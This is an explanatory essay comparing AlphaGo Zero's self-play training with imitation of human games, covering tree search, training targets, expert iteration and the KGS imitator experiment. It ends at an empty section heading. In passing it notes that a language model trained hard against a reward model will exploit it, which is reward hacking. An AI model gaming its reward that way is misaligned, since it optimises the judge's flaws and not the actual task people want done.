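# Can a text or move generator improve beyond human data without a judge? AlphaGo Zero's self-play compared with imitation

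## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A large language model learns by predicting text that people have written, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A game program can learn in the same way from the recorded games of strong players. People often claim that a system trained like this can at best reproduce its training data, and that it lacks a judge. A judge is anything that scores or selects outputs by their quality rather than their likeness to the training data. The standard example of a system with a judge is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind published in 2017. It used no human games and learned by playing against itself and seeing which side won.

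### The terms, with a taxi as the example

Suppose a company wants a program to drive taxis from the station to the hospital, and it has records of ten thousand trips by local drivers. The program is a generator. At each junction, it assigns a probability to each possible turn and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Together, these probabilities make up its policy. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues write the policy as Pr(a|s), the probability of playing move a in position s, in the AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A language model has the same kind of policy, where the position is the text so far and the move is the next token.

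Imitation learning means adjusting the program until it gives high probability to the turns the drivers took. If 60 drivers in 100 turned left at the bridge, the training penalty is smallest when the program gives "left" a probability of 0.6. The penalty doesn't depend on arrival times.

In reinforcement learning, the program drives, a clock times the trip, and training raises the probability of the turns that led to quick trips. The clock is a judge, and because it applies a fixed rule, it is an exact checker, like the scoring of a finished Go game. The company could also ask passengers which of two trips they preferred and train a neural network to predict their answers. That network would be a reward model, which is a learned judge, and its scores could be badly wrong for kinds of trips that no passenger rated.

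A value is an estimate, made partway through a task, of the score the judge will give at the end. In AlphaGo Zero, the value is a single number that estimates the chance of a win for the player whose turn it is. This estimate can be wrong even if the judge's score is always correct.

Temperature controls how the program draws from its policy. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the policy at a junction is 60% left, 30% straight on and 10% right. A temperature of 1 leaves these figures unchanged, 0.5 turns them into about 78, 20 and 2, and 2 turns them into about 47, 33 and 19. Close to zero, the program always goes left. A low enough temperature therefore removes rare choices, whether they were mistakes or a short cut that only one driver knew. Temperature is not a judge, because it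 uses no information about the quality of a choice.

Elo ratings measure playing strength from the results of games between pairs of players. In the usual formula, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which for 200 points is about three wins in four. Silver and colleagues rate two earlier versions of AlphaGo at 3,739 and 3,144, so the stronger should win about 97 games in 100. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding a thousand points to every rating would not change them.

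### The ceiling

Silver and colleagues put the claim cautiously. They write that expert data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and that even reliable data "may impose a ceiling on the performance of systems trained in this manner". By contrast, they say reinforcement learning allows a system "in principle" to exceed human capabilities.

One can reconstruct an argument for the ceiling from the fact that the probability of a whole trip is the product of the probabilities of its turns. If the program takes the whole trip so far into account and matches the drivers' probabilities exactly at every point, it produces each complete trip as often as the drivers did, so its average trip time is the same as theirs. It will sometimes match the fastest trip on record and sometimes the slowest.

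That result follows from arithmetic, but it covers an ideal copier that samples at temperature 1 and never reaches a junction missing from the records. A real network has to fill gaps between its training cases and never fits those cases perfectly, and its users often lower the temperature. Whether a real imitator stays under the ceiling is therefore an empirical question, which is presumably why the paper uses "may".

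The argument carries over from Go to text because the training is similar. *Planning in LLMs*, a blog post that rereads the AlphaGo papers with language models in mind, points out that the first AlphaGo learned to predict the next move in expert games, which is the same kind of target as predicting the next token of internet text. The parallel is weaker for judging results, because text has no equivalent of the rules of Go to determine whether a paragraph is good.

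In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, the lead author of AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make the broader prediction that agents will acquire superhuman capabilities "by learning predominantly from experience". In the opening passage, which *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) reproduces, they credit human data with language models that can write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents. But Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, quotes them as saying that in mathematics, coding and science the knowledge extracted from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit". The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the essay to Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, his thesis that methods which learn with massive computation and little built-in knowledge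 eventually beat those that rely on human insight.

Running out of useful data is a different problem from a ceiling on imitators' performance. The data could run out even if the systems trained on it were already better than the people who wrote it, and a ceiling could remain even if people kept producing more text.

Sutton has since gone further. He and his former student Khurram Javed call synthetic data (training data that a machine produced) "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Taken literally, this seems at odds with AlphaGo Zero, which trained entirely on machine-generated games. But the rules of Go gave each of those games a result, which machine-written essays lack.

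The most pessimistic version of the claim is that models get worse when they learn from their own output. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026) reports on a paper by Hector Zenil against such self-training and gives model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy over repeated rounds, as the most likely outcome. This is a stronger claim than the ceiling, under which the system would only level off. "Inevitable" is a strong word, because the outcome depends heavily on whether anything selects the output before the next round of training.

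### Where does improvement come from?

The most useful statement of the claim is in a comment under *Planning in LLMs*, a post that discusses whether a language model could learn from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero did. People could not rank the gibberish an untrained model produces, so the post suggests that a second, already trained language model might rank it, perhaps starting with very short strings.

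The commenter replied that one should ask where the improvement in any such bootstrap comes from. Either the system acquires new data, and one should be able to name the source, or it uses computation to draw out something already implicit in the model.

In Go the two are equivalent. A simulator that applies the rules correctly can produce every possible game, and nothing outside those games matters to Go. Each time the program searches further ahead, it finds new facts about the game using only computation. The commenter contrasts this with MuZero, a later DeepMind program that searches in a learned model of the game. That model might have missed a rule, so MuZero needs some real games to correct it.

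A language model that trains on its own worked answers is in another position. It can reason at length, reach a better answer than its first guess, and then train to give the better answer straight away. The commenter counts this as a real gain, but one that adds no information about the outside world. (A taxi driver can sit at home with a map and work out a faster route. No amount of thinking will tell her that the bridge closed this morning.)

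On this view, the finished model in the post's scheme has no facts to pass on beyond those it already contains, and it does no long computation that the student could learn to shorten. The commenter expects the student to find some peculiar gibberish that the finished model happens to score highly, and to learn almost nothing else.

The post raises Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, as a partial counterexample, because 80% of the training data for its third version came from the second. The answer was that the second version had been transcribing real recordings. If each version instead invented its own material without any audio, nobody should expect the seventh to be far better.

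Another participant thought the pessimism was overdone. Gains from reusing what a model already contains must have a limit, but nobody has shown that the limit is low. A model could write a correct chain of reasoning, plant an error in it, try to recover from the error, check the recovery against the original and train on the successes. That should work as long as recognising a good output is easier than producing one. Even this participant ruled out a "ChatGPT-Zero", meaning a language model trained with no human text or human judgement at any stage, even in creating the initial judge.

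The reply was harsher. Gains of this kind had so far stopped after two or three rounds, and there was a reason to expect it: once a model has trained to produce only the outputs it rated as better, its outputs all look alike to it and the ratings no longer separate them. The post's author still thought a ChatGPT-Zero conceivable with many orders of magnitude more computation, since evolution had produced language from nothing. (Evolution did have a judge, though a slow one. Organisms that did badly left fewer descendants.)

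None of this is experimental evidence. The "two or three rounds" is one person's summary of the field, probably from late 2023, judging by the post's references to Google's Gemini and OpenAI's Q* as recent news. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned from checkable answers, came later. The question about the source of improvement has aged better than the forecast because it applies to any system, including ones nobody in the thread had seen.

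### Three meanings of "beyond human data"

Going beyond human data could mean doing better than the average contributor to the corpus. How hard that is depends on the corpus. A program might beat the average taxi driver just by avoiding the wrong turns that tired people make at night, but it would have to be very strong to beat the average player in a collection of professional Go games.

Improving beyond human data could mean doing better than the best contributor, which is what people usually mean by "superhuman". In Go, a match can test this. With text, one must first define "best". No one person writes competently on tax law, organic chemistry and Portuguese grammar, so a language model may exceed every contributor in breadth while the best specialist in each field still outperforms it there.

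Improving beyond human data could also mean producing something unlike anything recorded. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer variations that were previously unknown. But novel play can be weak. The same program began by placing stones at random, which must have produced many positions that no human game contains, and after ten hours of training it favoured a weak corner move. Strength doesn't require novelty either, since a player who used only familiar moves but never chose the wrong one could beat everyone.

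Evidence for one of these meanings is therefore poor evidence for the others. The ceiling argument implies that an ideal copier can't beat the drivers' average or make a trip that nobody made, but it doesn't directly apply to a program that makes the best driver's choices more consistently than the best driver does.

### Three places for a judge

A judge can act before training by choosing the data. The taxi company might throw out every trip longer than fifteen minutes and let the program imitate the rest. The training would still be pure imitation, but of better drivers. This judging is easy to overlook because people have often done it before the machine learning starts. AlphaGo's first networks learned from expert games, so somebody had already decided whose games were worth copying. At least some published text has also passed editors and referees. A generator "without a judge" may well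 have benefited from this kind of selection.

A judge can also set the training signal. The judge scores the generator's outputs, and training shifts the policy towards what scored well. The changed policy then produces different outputs for the judge to score, and the cycle can repeat many times. A flawed judge does the most damage in this role because, as the commenter under *Planning in LLMs* notes, a language model will exploit a reward model if it is trained against it hard enough.

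Finally, a judge can choose among outputs at the time of use, without any training. If each answer from a generator has a probability p of being right, and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of n answers is right is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 1% chance per answer and a hundred answers, that is about 63%. A judge that can recognise the right answer therefore turns a poor generator into a fairly good system, though it cannot pick an answer the generator never produces. Selection alone doesn't improve the generator, so the gain outlasts the judge only if the selected outputs go back into training. AlphaGo Zero's training loop does something similar with the moves its lookahead search favours.

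The original AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, had judges in all three places. After learning from expert games, its policy network played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. *Planning in LLMs* reports that the resulting network, without any lookahead, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

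DeepMind nevertheless left that network out of the finished program because the search worked better with the network that only imitated experts. The developers presumed this was because human players consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. They instead used the stronger network to play out games from 30 million positions, and trained a value network to predict the results. In matches, the program took its candidate moves from the imitation network and chose among them using the value network's predictions and the results of quick simulated games.

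## AlphaGo Zero: how self-play turns game results into training targets

AlphaGo Zero's neural network started with random weights. It played both sides of each game, using a lookahead search to choose every move. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. The search used the adjusted network to play the next games. According to DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), each round improved the program by a small amount.

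A game of Go can last 250 moves or more, and its result is a single win or loss. Most of the algorithm exists to turn that one result into a correction for every move.

### One network and a search

The network takes the board as a 19 × 19 grid with 17 layers. Eight layers mark the current player's stones in the present position and the seven before it, eight do the same for the opponent, and one shows whose turn it is. The earlier positions matter because the rules forbid repetitions. The network outputs p, a list of 362 probabilities for the 361 points and a pass, and a value v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A v of 0.4 corresponds to a 70% chance of winning.

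Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) looks ahead before choosing a move, instead of always playing the most probable move in p. It can't check every continuation because there are too many. In a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, puts the number at roughly 361^300. MCTS examines a tiny part of that tree, using p to limit how many moves it tries in each position and v to stop long before the end of the game.

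AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move in training. A simulation follows one line of play through the positions explored so far and usually adds one new position at the end. For every move a from a position s, the program stores a visit count N(s,a), the mean value Q(s,a) of the positions that simulations have reached through that move, and a prior probability P(s,a), which comes from p.

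At each step down the tree, the program follows the move with the highest Q + U. Silver and colleagues define U by a variant of a formula called PUCT:

U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s,a))

The constant c sets how much the search explores. A move's U starts large if the network assigns the move a high probability, and it shrinks each time the search tries that move. It grows slowly while the search tries other moves, so the search eventually returns to neglected moves. After many visits U is small, and the choice depends mainly on Q.

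When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and runs the network on it once. The output p gives the priors for the moves from that position, and v estimates the game's result. If the game has ended there, the program uses the actual result under the rules instead of v.

To back up the result, the program then goes back along the path, adds one to each visit count and updates each Q. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, the sign of the value alternates from one move to the next.

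Averaging makes a search less vulnerable to a single bad evaluation than alpha-beta search, the method in conventional chess programs. Alpha-beta search assumes the best reply at every level, so one badly overrated position can determine the move it chooses. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the paper on AlphaGo Zero's successor AlphaZero, argues that a network's errors tend to cancel when the search averages over many positions.

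After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts at the top of the tree into move probabilities, which Silver and colleagues call π. At temperature 1, a move's probability is its share of the visits. Visit counts are steadier than Q values because one lucky evaluation can give a move a high Q, but the move collects many visits only if its Q stays high.

### Ten simulations by hand

Suppose a position has only two legal moves, A and B, and the network gives them priors of 0.7 and 0.3. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that every simulation through A returns −0.2 and every simulation through B returns +0.4, from the point of view of the player to move. In a real search, these values would change as the tree grew. The constant c is 1, an unvisited move has a Q of zero, and the prior breaks the tie at the start.

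| Simulation | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | Move followed | Visits so far (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | A | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | B | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.61 | B | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.57 | B | 1, 3 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | B | 1, 4 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.53 | A | 2, 4 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.55 | B | 2, 5 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.53 | B | 2, 6 |
| 9 | 0.46 | 0.52 | B | 2, 7 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | B | 2, 8 |

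For the second simulation, A scores −0.2 + 0.7 × √1 / 2 = 0.15 and B scores 0 + 0.3 × √1 / 1 = 0.30, so the search picks B. By the sixth, A has gone unvisited long enough for its U to outweigh its poor value, and the search picks A. That visit lowers A's U, so the search returns to B.

A ends with 2 visits and B with 8, so π is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The network gave A more than twice the probability of B, and the search reversed that ranking. With 1,600 simulations and the same fixed values, A's share would fall to about 3%.

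The calculation used no outside information. The network's two outputs were inconsistent, since p gave A the higher probability while v gave the position after B the higher value. Looking one move ahead revealed the inconsistency. The commenter under *Planning in LLMs* described this kind of gain as computation drawing out something already implicit in the model. The gain depends on the values being accurate, though. If A were really the winning move and v had ranked the two positions in the wrong order, the same ten simulations would have produced the same target, and training would have made the network worse.

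### The training targets

For each position in a finished game, the program stores the position s, the search probabilities π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then reduces this loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result. If v was 0.1, the penalty is 0.81 if the player won and 1.21 if the player lost. The second term penalises the gap between the network's move probabilities and those of the search. In the example, it starts at about 1.03 and reaches its minimum of about 0.50 when p equals 0.2 and 0.8. The last term discourages large network weights θ, to prevent the network from fitting chance patterns in the training games. Here c is a small constant, unrelated to the one in PUCT.

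The target for p does not depend on who won. If the player in the example had lost, the target would still have been 0.2 and 0.8. Jang strongly emphasizes this because it means every move gets its own correction, even in a lost game.

Jang contrasts it with imitating the winner. Suppose two equally strong players meet in 100 games of 300 moves, and one wins 51 of them because it found one clever move in one game. A program trained on the winners' moves would have to learn from that single move among thousands that teach it nothing new. Jang accepts that such methods can work given millions of games, because the useful moves add up. But they need a way to work out which moves led to the wins, and AlphaGo Zero avoids this problem because its search proposes a better move for the current position.

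Silver and colleagues describe the loop as a form of policy iteration, a much older algorithm that alternates between policy evaluation, which estimates how well the current policy does from each position, and policy improvement, which uses those estimates to choose better moves. In AlphaGo Zero, self-play performs the evaluation, because z records how games turn out when the search picks the moves, and v learns to predict z. The search performs the improvement, and p learns to predict the moves it chooses. More accurate values help the search choose better moves, and the results of games played with those moves are a better guide to the value of a position.

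In a problem small enough for exact calculation, policy iteration never makes the policy worse. Go is far too large for that, so both steps are approximate. When the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether the search is guaranteed to beat the raw policy, Jang called the improvement a heuristic that works in practice. The search can go wrong if it runs too few simulations or relies on bad values. Jang gave the example of a program that resigns so readily that its recent training games contain no finished endgames. Its network could lose the ability to evaluate endgames, and the search would then carry those bad values back to earlier moves.

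The same dependence explains how the program gets started. At first p and v are both noise, so searching with them achieves little. But even random games end, and the rules score them correctly. The result of an almost finished game is easy to predict, so v becomes reliable there first, and the search can then use it to find better moves slightly earlier in the game. Jang reports that about 50,000 random games on a 9 × 9 board are enough to train a fairly good value function. That figure comes from his own project, and nobody has reviewed it.

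### Imitating a teacher that improves

The part of training that adjusts p is imitation learning, with the same form of penalty as for copying human moves. Here, however, the network copies a search that uses the network itself, so as the network gets better at copying the search, the search improves too. Within a single round, the network is unlikely to surpass the search it is copying, so something like the ceiling on imitators still applies, but that ceiling rises before the next round.

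In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same idea at University College London and called it expert iteration. The tree search is the expert, and the network is its apprentice. They tried it on 9 × 9 Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

Their experiments measured copying and improvement separately. They first trained a network, the apprentice, to copy a plain tree search that used 10,000 simulations per move and no network. Without any lookahead, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against that search, so the two were about equally strong. When the apprentice guided the search, the guided search beat the plain one in 97% of games. Doubling the plain search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original. Over later rounds, apprentices became clearly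 stronger than the experts, the searches that apprentices learn from, of earlier rounds.

Copying alone doesn't have this effect. Anthony and colleagues cite an earlier Atari experiment in which a network trained on 800,000 moves from a tree search still played much worse than the search. The search was fixed and didn't use the network, so improvements in the network couldn't improve the search.

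They also tested what the apprentice should copy. One network learned only the move the search chose, and another learned each move's share of the visits, as AlphaGo Zero does. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger, probably because visit shares show how much a mistake matters. If the search divided its visits evenly between two moves, confusing them does little harm, so the network can trade accuracy there for accuracy in positions where one move is much better.

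The finished Hex program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used 10,000 simulations per move. It still won 59% when MoHex used ten times as many. A stronger version of MoHex existed, but the team could not obtain it for a match. The first version of the team's paper appeared after DeepMind submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before DeepMind published it. The team estimates that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times more computation in training, so the loop works with far less computation, at least in a simpler game.

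### Three judges

Of AlphaGo Zero's three judges, the exact one is the scoring of a finished game, which produces the result z. Human players stop when they agree that the outcome is clear, and they remove hopeless stones by agreement. A program needs a rule that doesn't depend on agreement, so AlphaGo Zero trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which counts each player's stones and the empty areas that touch only that player's stones. If a hopeless group is never captured, its stones still count for their owner.

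The value v is a learned judge that scores positions during the search, before the game has a result. Like any reward model, it could be exploited if nothing corrected it. If v overrates a certain kind of position, the search will favour such positions, the program will lose some of the games that follow, and training on z will lower v for those positions. This correction requires an opponent that exploits the error, but in self-play the opponent has the same weaknesses. Later attacks on the Go program KataGo exploited errors that had survived self-play for this reason.

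Resignation means these two judges are not fully separate. To save computation, the program resigned when the search's values fell below a threshold, so z in those games came from a prediction instead of a final count. Silver and colleagues therefore switched resignation off in 10% of the games and used those games to set the threshold so that the program could have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned. Jang recommends the same precaution because games played to the end also keep the value function accurate in late positions.

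The third judge was a gate that decided which network could produce training games. After every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The gate also relied on the exact checker to count wins, but it evaluated whole players rather than single moves.

A score of 55% corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. A new network of equal strength would pass by chance roughly one time in fifty. The threshold also delays real improvements, because a new network that was 20 points stronger would fail about four times in five.

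AlphaZero dropped the gate. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues explain that the program keeps a single network, updates it continually and always generates games with the latest version. It beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. This shows that a program can reach that level without a gate, but it doesn't prove that removing the gate helped, because AlphaZero also trained on 21 million games of Go, compared with 4.9 million for the older program. Anthony and colleagues didn't find a gate necessary in Hex either, and using one would have required too much computation.

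### Equal opponents and varied games

Self-play also provides an evenly matched opponent. A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game, even when she finds good moves. A value function trained on her games would learn to predict a loss from every position, which is accurate but can't help her choose between moves. A game's result carries one bit of information when both sides are equally likely to win, and about 0.08 bits on average when one side wins 99% of the time.

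A fixed opponent is therefore useful for training only for a while. Once the learner wins nearly every game, the results again carry little information. In AlphaGo Zero, the same network plays both sides, so the opponent improves as fast as the learner and the results stay close to even.

In self-play, two copies of one player may keep repeating the same game. One way AlphaGo Zero reduces this repetition is by choosing the first 30 moves of each training game at random, in proportion to their visit counts (temperature 1). In the worked example, it would play A one time in five. After the first 30 moves, it plays the move with the most visits.

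AlphaGo Zero also adds random noise to the priors at the top of the search tree. Each move's prior becomes 75% network probability and 25% noise. The noise comes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which puts most of its weight on a few moves, different each time. If a fifth of the noise lands on a move that the network had practically ruled out, the move's prior rises from near zero to about 0.05. The search will then try the move, but will soon stop exploring it if the positions it leads to have poor values.

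Without this noise, a mistake could perpetuate itself, because a move with a prior near zero gets almost no visits, and training on those visits would lower its prior further. Anthony and colleagues instead used a search formula that always tried every move from the current position at least once.

Temperature and noise only add moves that the network would otherwise miss. The search and the game results determine which of these moves the next version still plays.

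### Three days of training

During the main run, which lasted about three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds per move, and trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions each. The batches came from the most recent 500,000 games, so the results of old, weak play gradually dropped out of the training data. If games averaged 150 moves, the run used more than a trillion simulations.

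The game results amount to very little data. A win or loss is at most one bit, so the results of 4.9 million games would fit into about 600 kilobytes. The search added far more data by applying the rules of Go to positions that nobody had ever played.

Silver and colleagues published games from different stages of training. After 3 hours, the program concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. At 19 hours, its games showed the fundamentals of keeping groups of stones alive and balancing influence against territory. A game from hour 70 contains several battles at once and ends in a half-point win.

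AlphaGo Zero learned some parts of Go in a different order from people. Beginners learn about ladders, capturing sequences that can run diagonally across the whole board, in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. This is probably because the result of a ladder comes many moves after it starts, and the search has to extend the line one position at a time, while a person can follow the repeating pattern to the edge of the board by eye.

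AlphaGo Zero's best documented rediscoveries are corner sequences called joseki. Silver and colleagues recorded when five common joseki first appeared in self-play and which sequences the program played most often. At 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner on the third line from both edges. Professionals also play this sequence often, but the program later switched to a new variation.

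AlphaZero repeated the pattern in chess, independently discovering each of the 12 most common openings in a large database of human games. These openings seem to be more than conventions that players hand down. With enough computation, much of what expert games contain can also be recovered from the rules.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 in a formal match with the same time limits as the Lee Sedol games. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four of Google's AI processors, while AlphaGo Lee used 48, so faster hardware does not explain the result. But AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so the match alone can't show how much self-play contributed. Measuring that requires a comparison with a network of the same design that learned from human games.

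DeepMind then trained a larger network for about 40 days and 29 million games. This version won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Master used the same algorithm and type of network, but it was first trained on human games and used some handcrafted features.

Jang estimates that work like this, which once took a DeepMind research team and millions of dollars, now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing, thanks partly to AI coding tools. He still suggests starting from human games or an existing program's games, to check that everything works before trying to learn from scratch.

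### What DeepMind built in

The phrase "without human knowledge" in the AlphaGo Zero paper's title refers to knowledge of how to play well. The program still had a perfect simulator of the rules, which gave the legal moves in each position and the result of each move. It also had the scoring rule and a limit of 722 moves per game, and its network had a grid structure that matched the board.

AlphaGo Zero also used the symmetries of Go. Rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change who is winning, so each position yields eight training positions, and the search randomly rotated or reflected each position before evaluating it. The network's input always showed the board from the perspective of the player to move, because swapping the colours also leaves the game unchanged, apart from the points White receives for moving second.

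Silver and colleagues list these items and state that there were no others. The program even had to learn not to fill in the empty points that keep its own stones alive. All earlier Go programs had a rule that prevented this mistake. The list covers only knowledge of Go, and people also made more general choices. The network design came from image recognition, and an automatic procedure tuned the search settings using a network from a preliminary run.

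Some items on the list turned out to be unnecessary. AlphaZero used no symmetry, even in Go, and it kept the same search settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), except for the amount of noise. In chess it won 28 games against the champion program Stockfish and drew 72. In shogi it won 90 of 100 against the champion program Elmo and lost 8. Although the learning method was general, *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and that one trained for chess cannot play Go well.

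Patel told Jang that AlphaGo impressed him less the more he understood it, because its designers had supplied an explicit tree search and a rule for how much to explore. Jang disagreed, saying he finds it remarkable that a network with about ten layers can learn to reproduce the results of such a deep search in a single pass. Patel was talking about the search, a human invention that DeepMind built in from the start, while Jang was talking about the network, whose knowledge of Go came from running that search.

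That search also depends on Go having few enough moves for the search to return to the same one many times, and on rules that determine the winner. Jang doubts that PUCT would suit a language model's reasoning, because the model would almost never produce the same thought twice, so most visit counts would stay at one. He doesn't rule out other forms of lookahead, particularly in mathematics, where a line of argument can be checked and abandoned.

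## The same network trained on human games

To measure how much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from self-play, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design on human games and compared the two. The second network trained for three days, as long as the main self-play run, on games that amateurs had played online, on the KGS Go Server.

The imitator's loss had the same form as AlphaGo Zero's, but with a different target for the moves. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to match the share of search visits each move received. The imitator's target gave the human player's move a probability of 1 and every other move 0, even if the decision had been close. The winner of the game was still the target for the value v, but errors in v counted only a hundredth as much as in AlphaGo Zero's loss.

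DeepMind chose that low weight because an earlier network had overfitted. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper on the original AlphaGo, describes a network trained to predict the winners of KGS games. All the positions in a game share one result, and successive positions differ by a single stone, so the network memorised games instead of learning to evaluate positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The later imitator, which had the low weight and a single network for both moves and values, had an error of 0.177 on its training games and 0.185 on new ones.

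### A better mimic and a weaker player

On KGS games outside its training set, the imitator's most probable move matched the human's in 60.4% of positions. The original AlphaGo's imitation network matched the human's move in 57.0%, and the best result from any other group before that was 44.4%.

Silver and colleagues also tested the networks on professional games from the GoKifu collection. The imitator matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions. AlphaGo Zero's network matched it in 49.0% after three days of training, and the larger network, trained for 40 days, matched it in 51.3%.

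The network trained on human games was also stronger at first, because AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. But AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training and was much stronger by the end.

Move-prediction accuracy gives no credit for a move that is better than the professional's, and it counts a harmless alternative and a losing blunder as the same miss. Suppose two programs each choose a move in 100 professional positions. Program A matches the professional 54 times, plays something equally good 40 times and blunders 6 times. Program B matches 49 times, plays something at least as good 50 times and blunders once. B is less like the professional and far stronger. (These figures are invented. Nobody graded the real misses this way.)

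Imitation can even require a mistake. If 60% of amateurs fall into a trap, training on their games makes the losing move the network's first choice. AlphaGo Zero's search could look a few moves further, reach the position where the stones are captured, and shift its visits to other moves. The network would then learn to avoid the trap.

Among networks trained to imitate humans, though, accuracy in predicting human moves is a good sign of playing strength. In 2016, Silver and colleagues found that small gains in accuracy made AlphaGo much stronger. A network that predicts human moves badly has usually failed to learn something the humans knew, and the moves it plays instead are rarely better.

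Many positions have several good moves, so the 49.0% figure doesn't mean that professionals misplay half their moves. Even the imitator was trained only to predict human moves, and its prediction still differed from the professional's move in 46% of positions, which isn't evidence that the professionals were wrong.

For the same reason, the accuracy figures only weakly support Silver and colleagues' suggestion that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". The gap is only about five percentage points, and the stronger 40-day network agreed with professionals slightly more often than the three-day one. The previously unknown corner sequences are better evidence of a different strategy.

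In chess, too, a weaker program can predict human moves better than a stronger one. *Aligning superhuman AI with human behaviour* (2020) describes Maia, a set of nine networks that each learned to predict the moves of players in one rating range. They predicted 46% to 52% of human moves, more than Stockfish and Leela, which are much stronger engines. Leela learned through self-play, as AlphaZero did. Each Maia network was most accurate on players rated near those it had trained on.

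### Predicting the winner

In the preprint of the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues wrote that supervised learning (here, imitation) "was better at predicting the outcome of human professional games". Their table shows the opposite. The imitator's mean squared error on those outcomes was 0.207, compared with 0.177 for the three-day AlphaGo Zero network and 0.180 for the 40-day one. In the Nature version, they changed the sentence to say that supervised learning was better at predicting professional moves, which agrees with the table.

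On this scale, a network that predicted even odds for every game would have an error of 0.25. The network trained on human games improved on that by 0.043, and AlphaGo Zero improved on it by 0.073 after three days of training, although it had never trained on a human game.

There are at least two likely reasons. AlphaGo Zero gave its value errors full weight in training, which it could do because it had millions of separate games to learn from. Its game results were probably also more informative. Amateurs often lose from winning positions, so the result of an amateur game is a noisy label for the positions in the middle of it.

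The 40-day network was far stronger than the three-day one but no better at this test. The difference of 0.003 may be chance. Another possible explanation is that v estimates who would win if AlphaGo Zero played both sides from the given position, and professionals don't finish their games the way AlphaGo Zero would.

Another experiment in the paper gives an idea of how heavily a program that searches depends on its value estimates. Silver and colleagues trained networks of different designs on the same fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's games and gave each of them AlphaGo Zero's search. Using one network for moves and values, instead of two separate networks, made move prediction slightly less accurate but reduced the value error. The program gained around 600 Elo points, partly because the single network was also faster to run. The imitator's poorer value estimates could therefore explain a good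 part of its defeat, if it was searching when it lost.

### The imitator probably searched too

The player trained on human games almost certainly used search when it was rated. The ratings come from a plot of AlphaGo Zero's progress in which every version uses Monte Carlo tree search, with 0.4 seconds per move. In the caption, Silver and colleagues call the imitator "a similar player trained by supervised learning from human data". They don't say that it searched, but a player without search would hardly be similar, and comparing it with AlphaGo Zero would be a poor test of the training methods.

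If so, the imitator had a judge when it played. Its search scored positions with v and, where a line of play reached the end of the game, with the rules. No judge scored its moves during training, however. The network copied the loser's moves as faithfully as the winner's, and the results of the games only trained v, at low weight. (The two outputs share most of the network's layers, so the results may have had some slight influence on the moves.)

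When the imitator's search found a better move than its network had suggested, the program played that move, but the network never learned from it, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network was trained on the moves its search found. The comparison therefore mainly tests the effect of feeding search results back into the network. It can't show whether the imitator would have beaten the amateurs it copied if it had played without search. Later experimenters tested that question in chess with an imitator called ChessFormer.

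### What else differed

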